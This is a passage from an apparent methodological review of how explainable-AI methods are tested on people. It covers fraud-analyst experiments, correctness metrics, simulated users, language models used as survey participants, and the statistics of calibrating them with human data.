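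Older checks miss many participants who seem to use AI. Flagged participants tended to take longer than the others (a median of 607 seconds compared with 372), though the difference was not significant, so a filter for suspiciously fast responses would not catch them. Two human raters missed 11 of the participants whom the automatic rules had flagged. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on MTurk, at least 27.5% still seemed to have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but the original group had only four flagged participants, so the difference could be due to chance.

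The survey relied partly on open-ended questions, while participants in most explanation studies mainly click on options. They may be less tempted to use a language model for that, but such use would also be harder to detect. Flagged participants answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly less often (67.4% compared with 90.9%), although the language models tested got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants answered such questions themselves without paying attention. If so, pasted text may be a useful sign that a participant's other answers are careless. The data predate the wide availability of AI agents that can operate a browser, so current rates may differ.

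### Two studies with professional fraud analysts

Expert participants avoid some of these problems, but they are scarce. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review online purchases. Normally, a model gives each purchase a risk score, and the analysts review the uncertain cases.

The study used 1,300 real purchases, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first judged 200 from the purchase details alone, then another 200 with the risk score as well. For the last 900, they saw the score with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees), with 300 purchases for each method. All three methods used the same format, a list of the six most important features colored red or green. The researchers measured accuracy, decision time and the analysts' opinions of the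 explanations.

The risk score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover part of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, describe this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several researchers from the first study, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and a more realistic design. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They used 500 purchases per condition and added two placebo conditions, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

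The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure with the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. In their calculation, approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 costs the shop $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate purchase of the same size costs only $80 on average, because some customers pay another way and most come back. They chose these weights after the experiment, using sales data and the analysts' advice.

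| Shown to analysts | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and risk score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
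| Score with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score with irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the second study, the risk score made analysts both faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce lost revenue. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue over the score alone, and two of the three methods made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos gave similar results to the real explanations. Analysts reported more confidence with LIME and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, but did not escalate significantly fewer purchases.

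The times for 2022 include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation. Analysts escalated 5.9% of purchases without the score and 2.2% with it, so the penalty accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved.

Accuracy is a poor measure at a realistic fraud rate. Someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would lose about 13% of the revenue if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value. Analysts shown LIME explanations had the highest accuracy and the largest loss, although neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone.

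The fraud rate alone does not explain why the two studies disagree about the risk score. The second paper reports accuracy separately for fraudulent and legitimate purchases, so readers can recalculate the results as if half the purchases had been fraudulent. The score then still raises accuracy, from about 65% to 69%, whereas in the first study it lowered accuracy by 11 points. The analysts must have behaved differently. They may have expected less fraud, benefited from the option to escalate or learned from the first experiment. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which one mattered.

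The more realistic fraud rate also made the estimates of how much fraud analysts caught less precise. With 15% fraud, 500 purchases contain only about 75 fraudulent ones, fewer than the 100 to 150 per condition in the first study. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the explanations. A ten-point difference could easily be chance with so few cases, but it would be serious if it were real. Detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 2,550 purchases per condition, about 383 of them fraudulent.

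Without the escalation penalty, the 3,500 decisions in the second study took about 45 hours, or 15 hours per analyst. Even at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that labour would cost only $4,500. The larger version would take almost 230 hours, or about two working weeks per analyst. An employer may refuse to release its whole fraud team for that long, whatever the researchers can pay.

### What three analysts can show

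With only three analysts, the researchers could not assign a separate group to each condition, so they randomly assigned purchases to conditions instead. This design can show how explanations affect these three analysts, who were the company's entire team. For that company, the second study is useful evidence against adding these explanations to the review screen.

With only three participants, the study is much weaker evidence about fraud analysts elsewhere. If the true effect of an explanation varies between analysts with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the average for three analysts has a standard error of about 2.9 points, however many purchases they review. In interviews, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that made no sense and working faster that way, while another checked them carefully. A different team of three could have a different mix of habits.

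Both studies also showed the information in a fixed order, with explanations last, so practice could have affected the comparisons. Practice should make people faster, so it probably wasn't the reason they slowed down when given explanations. But some analysts seem to have checked the explanations more thoroughly than they would have at work, which may have exaggerated the delay. A better design would mix the conditions from the start and include analysts from several companies, but recruitment would be harder.

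### How many papers test explanations on people

Studies with any human participants are uncommon in this field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* reports a search of the Scopus database that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned something like a "user test" or "human evaluation" in their titles or abstracts. The reviewers read them and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested explanations on people, which is 54% of that group and 0.7% of all the papers found.

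The true share is probably higher than 0.7%, because the reviewers did not check the other 18,001 papers. Their search terms included "user" followed by "test", "trial" or "interview", but not "user study", the most common name for such research. Peters and Carman found 220 user studies, far more than 128, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 11% of the papers in their sample. The reviewers note that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. Their survey does not show how often cost was the reason.

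### Shared platforms

Shared software can reduce the design work. OpenHEXAI provides seven datasets on topics such as credit and criminal justice, trained models, six feature attribution methods and a ready-made website for running studies. It also calculates common measures of accuracy and reliance, estimates costs and includes a checklist for reporting how researchers ran the study. HIVE's code is also public, and Ramaswamy, one of its co-authors, has used it with colleagues to set up studies of example-based and concept-based explanations.

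Ma and colleagues used OpenHEXAI to compare four methods on two datasets. Each participant made 20 decisions, and each condition had about 30 people.

| Shown to participants | Credit risk: accuracy | Reoffending: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Case details only | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| Details and prediction | 62.4% | 54.5% |
| Prediction with LIME | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| Prediction with SHAP | 75.8% | 57.0% |
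| Prediction with SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| Prediction with integrated gradients | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| AI alone | 67.5% | 59.5% |

People with SHAP or integrated gradients did better than the AI alone on credit risk, but no condition did better than the AI alone on reoffending. A platform with several datasets makes such differences between tasks easier to find, but the ranking of the methods is tentative because the groups were so small.

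The researchers also calculated that a future study would need 154 people for credit risk and 22,395 for reoffending to detect differences between the six conditions with 80% power. At $5.39 per person, that would cost about $830 or $120,700. The reoffending figure is not useful for planning because it mainly reflects the lack of a clear effect in the pilot. The average scores on reoffending had a standard deviation of about two percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce, and a power analysis based on an effect close to zero gives a very large sample size.

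OpenHEXAI supports only tabular data, so researchers who want to test explanations of text or images still have to build much of the interface. A weakness in a shared platform can also affect every study that uses it. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study averaged only about four to eight seconds per decision, assuming the paper reports times in seconds. If that is too little time to read the explanation, studies that reuse the setup will have the same problem. The software also does not reduce the pay per participant or supply fraud analysts and loan officers, which is why some researchers want to replace people with models.

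## Simulated users and other cheaper substitutes

Researchers who cannot afford thousands of participants can compute a quality score for each explanation, train a model to do the participants' task, or put the study's questions to a language model. Automated scoring is already routine in industry. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. The five from large technology companies said they almost always default to automated judges for evaluating generated text, because they need results quickly and human ratings are often infeasible.

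### Automatic metrics

A common metric is correctness (also called faithfulness), or how closely an explanation matches what drove the system's output. In the loan experiment, suppose a feature attribution gives the missed payment the highest score. Researchers can delete the missed payment, run the system again and see how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, the attribution was probably wrong. When researchers have built the task themselves and know which part of the input matters, they can instead measure how much of that part the explanation highlights.

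These calculations need no participants and can cover thousands of items. But the result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted feature, and two metrics can give the same explanation conflicting scores. A correct explanation may still not help anyone. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between correctness scores and people's forward simulation accuracy, but the methods they compared also differed in appearance and complexity.

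In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the correctness of the explanations. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. Each line contained an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B) among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look but did not reveal the class. The researchers shifted the marked region so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the added peak or valley, depending on the group. Participants practiced on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for 20 more without feedback.

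| Correctness | Average accuracy | Change from the level above, in points (95% interval) | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −1.9 (−7.0 to 3.2) | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Scores in the 100% group varied more than the researchers had planned for, because some people worked out the rule and others stayed near chance. With this much variation, a study with about 50 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. Detecting a true difference of 6.6 points would take about 125 people per group.

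The flat stretch between 70% and 55% is also weaker evidence of a threshold in human understanding than it looks. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further fall of ten points or more, but people's accuracy at the 70% level was already only 4.4 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall unless the worse heatmaps misled them. The pattern may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as a threshold.

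Even so, the experiment shows why researchers should not treat a metric as a measure of benefit. A developer who raised correctness from 55% to 70% could report a large improvement, yet it would have made almost no difference to these participants. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, only 14 could describe the pattern afterwards.

Another kind of metric compares an explanation with one that people have marked as ideal. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied this practice on HotpotQA, a public ranking of systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles. Each system gives an answer and lists the sentences that support it. The ranking uses overlap scores such as F1, which combines the share of listed sentences that are relevant with the share of relevant sentences that are listed.

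One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. A system answered correctly, but its explanation listed one relevant sentence and one irrelevant one, and left out the other relevant sentence, which contains the answer. The explanation gets an F1 of 0.5. It would get the same score if it had included the sentence with the answer instead of the other relevant one, although a reader could then check the answer.

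The researchers collected crowdworkers' ratings for ten real systems and found that they correlated poorly with the automatic scores. The scores also became less informative the more often developers used them, an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people can prefer an explanation that helps them less, so ratings are an imperfect standard too. The comparison is good evidence that overlap scores cannot replace ratings, but it does not test whether the scores predict better decisions.

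### Training a model to do the task

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, a method that tests whether an explanation contains information useful for a particular task. Researchers collect many items and pair what a participant would see with the answer the participant should give. They train a model on most of these pairs and test it on the rest.

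For forward simulation in the loan experiment, the researchers would train the model to predict the system's decision from the application and the explanation. They would then train a second model on the applications alone. If the first model is right 90% of the time and the second 70% (invented figures), the explanation contains information about the system's decisions that the application does not readily provide.

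The SimEvals paper tested simulated users on forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and finding faults in a model. It concluded that they could identify which explanations would help people with each task, and it recommends using them to choose what to include in a user study.

A trained model can, however, use information that people would miss, such as a pattern in the second decimal place of the attribution scores. It may also learn from thousands of examples when a participant sees ten. A high score shows that the explanation contains useful information, but not that people can use it. A low score is a better reason to drop an explanation, although people may still benefit from it by using background knowledge the model lacks. The training data contain no human responses, so the method cannot show whether a confident tone or an attractive chart would make people follow bad advice.

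### Language models as participants

A surrogate participant is a model that answers a study's questions in place of a person. Language models can do this without special training, because researchers can give them the same instructions and examples they would give a person.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used them to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers. These explanations describe a model's internal workings in terms of broader concepts, each represented by a few words that activate it strongly. The procedure has three phases:

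1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, which concepts matter most for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations that could give the answers away.

The researchers ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, little more than OpenHEXAI budgeted for one participant. They varied the datasets, classifiers, explanation methods and prompts, and counted each version's result as a vote on which methods were better. Non-negative matrix factorization, which builds concepts from components that can only add to one another, ranked first overall. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings on a subset of the experiments.

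Agreement between language models does not show that people would agree with them, because the models may share habits. Poché and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that human participants would produce the same ranking.

A surrogate can also answer without using the explanation. When the prompts used real class names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini could classify the texts from its own knowledge. Explanations clearly helped only when labels such as "Class_0" replaced the names. Some of that gain may have come from working out what each label meant, which a person who saw the real names would not need to do.

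### Fourteen models and five human studies

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) compared surrogates with published human results. They gave adapted versions of five studies to 14 models that can process both text and images. For each model, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Original topic | What the models did | Conditions | Average correlation | Models with the exact human ranking |
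|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about blood alcohol | Answered 300 questions about an invented rule in each condition | 3 | 0.71 | 8 of 14 |
| Judging incomes with AI advice | Judged 416 cases in each condition | 3 | 0.67 | 4 of 14 |
| Choosing a recommended film | Rated how likely they were to see it | 6 | 0.76 | 0 of 14 |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | Chose new training data in five attempts | 3 | 0.57 | 6 of 14 |
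| Responding to a loan rejection | Rated 200 plans for getting approved | – | 0.51 | – |

The average across studies and models was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.67. The loan study has the lowest average, but it measures something different. Kenny and colleagues did not have human ratings of the same plans, so they tested whether models were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. People in the original study showed this tendency moderately, so a model that showed it very strongly would score higher but might resemble people less. Without the loan study, the overall average is about 0.68.

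Among the direct comparisons, the models did worst on improving the classifier, where the interval for the average ran from 0.21 to 0.64. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3.5 122B both reproduced the human ranking exactly, but their intervals ran from −1 to 1, the entire possible range, so a different sample of responses could have reversed the result.

The task was part of the problem. The researchers scored each attempt on 116 cases, so one case changed accuracy by almost a percentage point. They also had a language model review 420 of the responses, and it flagged 21% as contradicting numbers or rules in the prompt. A person who struggled with the dashboard might make different mistakes.

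The correlations for three conditions are also much coarser than they look. Three conditions have only six possible orders. If people rank them A, B, C, a surrogate without ties can get only these results:

| Surrogate's ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 |
| B, A, C or A, C, B | 0.5 |
| B, C, A or C, A, B | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | −1 |

A random order of three methods has a one-in-six chance of a perfect correlation and a one-in-two chance of a positive one. A correlation of 0.5 can occur whether the surrogate ranks the best method first (A, C, B) or second (B, A, C), and that difference matters a great deal to a researcher who wants the best method. The 14 models produced more exact matches than guessing would, but they are not 14 independent tests, because they come from a few companies and probably learned from similar data.

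The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human rankings. In the blood alcohol study, people averaged 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% without either. These averages are close enough that another sample of people might produce a different ranking, and a surrogate that disagreed with the published order could then be right.

No model was dependable across all the tasks. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly on the blood alcohol and income studies but scored −0.5 on improving the classifier. GPT-5 mini had the best overall average (0.88), ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 (0.71). Because GPT-5 mini was picked as the best of 14 models on these same five studies, its average probably overstates how well it would do on a sixth.

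### Why small differences are the hardest

Kenny and colleagues explain how a surrogate can get the ranking right even if its scores are wrong. Let H be the human average in a condition and e the surrogate's error, so that the surrogate's average is H + e. The gap between conditions A and B is then

surrogate gap = (H_A − H_B) + (e_A − e_B)

An error that is the same in both conditions cancels out. The surrogate is certain to preserve the order if

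|e_A − e_B| < |H_A − H_B|

In words, the difference between its errors must be smaller than the difference between the human averages.

For example, people in the blood alcohol study scored 4.6 points higher with counterfactual explanations than without explanations. Suppose that, without explanations, a surrogate scores 20 points higher than people do. If it scores 17 points too high with counterfactuals, its two errors differ by 3 points, and it still scores 1.6 points higher with counterfactuals than without explanations. If it scores only 14 points too high with counterfactuals, its errors differ by 6 points, and it scores 1.4 points lower with counterfactuals than without explanations.

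The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the surrogate scored 26 points too high with counterfactuals, its errors would also differ by 6 points, but it would show a larger difference than humans do, in the same order.

So surrogates are least dependable when two methods differ little in their effect on people, which is also when a human study needs the most participants. The next table illustrates this for two explanation methods in the loan experiment, with a standard deviation of 15 points between people. It assumes that the difference between the surrogate's errors on the two methods averages zero across pairs of methods, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 5-point figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one for a new task.

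| True human difference | People per group for 80% power | Chance that the surrogate reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points (d = 0.1) | 1,570 | 38% |
| 3 points (d = 0.2) | 393 | 27% |
| 7.5 points (d = 0.5) | 63 | 7% |
| 15 points (d = 1) | 16 | 0.1% |

Generating more responses would not improve the figures in the last column, because it reduces random variation but leaves the surrogate's systematic errors in place. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses were enough to recover 93.4% of the comparisons in the models' full results, and 300 were enough for 96.7%. These percentages measure agreement with a surrogate's own full results, which can themselves be wrong.

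Their data fit the argument about small differences. Across 26 pairs of conditions, more models ranked the two conditions in the same order as the human results when the human difference was larger (correlation 0.54). The evidence is limited because 14 of the pairs came from the film study and many pairs shared a condition.

### Replacing people or calibrating with them

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using surrogate data. In the first, researchers check that a model resembles people in one setting and then treat its answers as interchangeable with human answers in a related one. In the second, called statistical calibration, they also collect human responses in the new study and use them to correct for the model's errors.

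A surrogate that predicts accurately on average may still not be interchangeable with people. Suppose it overstates people's accuracy by two points when they see an explanation and understates it by two points when they don't. Its average error is zero, but it adds four points to the explanation's apparent benefit. The researcher would also need to know that the model had not been trained on the studies used to check it, because otherwise the match could come from memory. Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the ratings from the film study, and its answers correlated only weakly with them (0.21). This makes simple recall less likely but does not rule out other effects of training on the paper.

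Surrogates also tend to show effects where people show none. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 psychology and management experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. This is a serious weakness for research on explanations, where many human studies find no clear benefit.

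One calibration method, prediction-powered inference, works as follows for an average:

1. Collect responses from a group of people and calculate their average, H.
2. Have the surrogate predict the response of each of these people, and calculate the average prediction, S.
3. Have it predict responses for a much larger group drawn from the same population, and calculate that average, L.
4. Estimate the human average as H − λ(S − L), where λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

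Suppose 100 people average 68% on the loan applications, and the surrogate predicts 80% for them and 78% for 10,000 others. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 68 − 0.5 × (80 − 78) = 67%. The surrogate's 12-point overestimate cancels out because it raises both S and L. The correction uses only the prediction that these 100 people would score 2 points higher than the larger group. Researchers can apply the same approach to the difference between two conditions.

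The method assumes that the two groups come from the same population and that the surrogate did not learn from their responses, but the surrogate need not be accurate. The method also needs enough people to estimate the surrogate's errors well, and its result can still be wrong in a particular sample.

So far, the savings are small. In one application, 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size of 10,000 human decisions to at most 11,275. In another, based on two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. Both gains were small because the surrogates predicted individual responses poorly. With unlimited simulated responses, n human responses have an effective sample size of n/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. A correlation of 0.35 adds about 14%, while doubling the effective sample size requires a correlation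 of about 0.71.

If the ten-method comparison gained 13%, it would need about 7,450 people instead of 8,420. At $5 each, that would save around $4,800, before the cost of the extra analysis. Using surrogates for calibration is safer than using them to replace people, but it does not yet make large comparisons cheap.

### Evidence from simulated customers

Developers also use simulated users to test AI agents, such as customer service systems that can change an order. These tests show how a surrogate's errors can vary with the task and the people it stands for, although they do not involve explanations. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same agent, based on GPT-4o, and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a developer could mistake a change of simulated customer for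 an improvement in the agent.

The researchers then recruited people to play the customer on 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, an average of 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, 4.8 points below the simulated average, but at individual levels the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

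Some of the gap at the extremes is due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each, and a task that fails all five may still succeed on a sixth. But this would not explain why the gap averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

A study of explanations could have the same problem. If a surrogate resembles highly educated readers more than other readers, it may favor an explanation that many loan applicants would find hard to follow. Prompting it to play a different kind of person may not help. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which such prompts produced caricatures.

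### A staged procedure

The substitutes are most useful for deciding which explanations to test on people. Researchers could evaluate the ten loan explanation methods in four stages.

1. Check correctness with several automatic metrics, and drop only methods that clearly misrepresent the system. This stage fails if the metrics share a flaw or if researchers treat small differences between the remaining methods as a ranking.
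2. Train a model on what participants would see, as in SimEvals, and drop methods that add no useful information to the task. This stage can keep methods whose information people cannot use, and it can reward an explanation that gives away the answer.
3. Run the planned study with surrogates from several model families, using a few wordings of each prompt and including the prediction alone and a placebo. Drop methods that do much worse with every model. This stage fails if the models share a bias, if they can do the task without the explanation, or if the true differences are small.
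4. Test the remaining methods on people, with the same controls and enough participants to detect the smallest difference that matters.

Before the third stage, researchers can test the surrogates on a similar study with known human results, or on existing datasets such as the one Zimmermann and colleagues collected. They should also write down in advance how large a gap justifies dropping a method. Otherwise they can easily keep generating responses until a favored method comes out ahead.

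The most serious failure, in which the surrogates wrongly reject the best method, is hard to detect because the human study never includes that method and its results still look sound. Researchers can guard against this by adding one randomly chosen rejected method to the final study. If it does as well as the finalists, they have reason to distrust the screening, but a poor result is only weak evidence that the other methods were rightly rejected.

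Suppose three methods survive. Adding one rejected method, the prediction alone and a placebo gives the final study six conditions and 15 pairs to compare. To detect a difference of d = 0.2, it needs about 714 people per condition, or 4,280 in total, at a cost of about $21,400. Testing fewer methods makes this roughly half the cost of comparing ten conditions. The study still needs thousands of people because the surrogates cannot establish small differences between the surviving methods.
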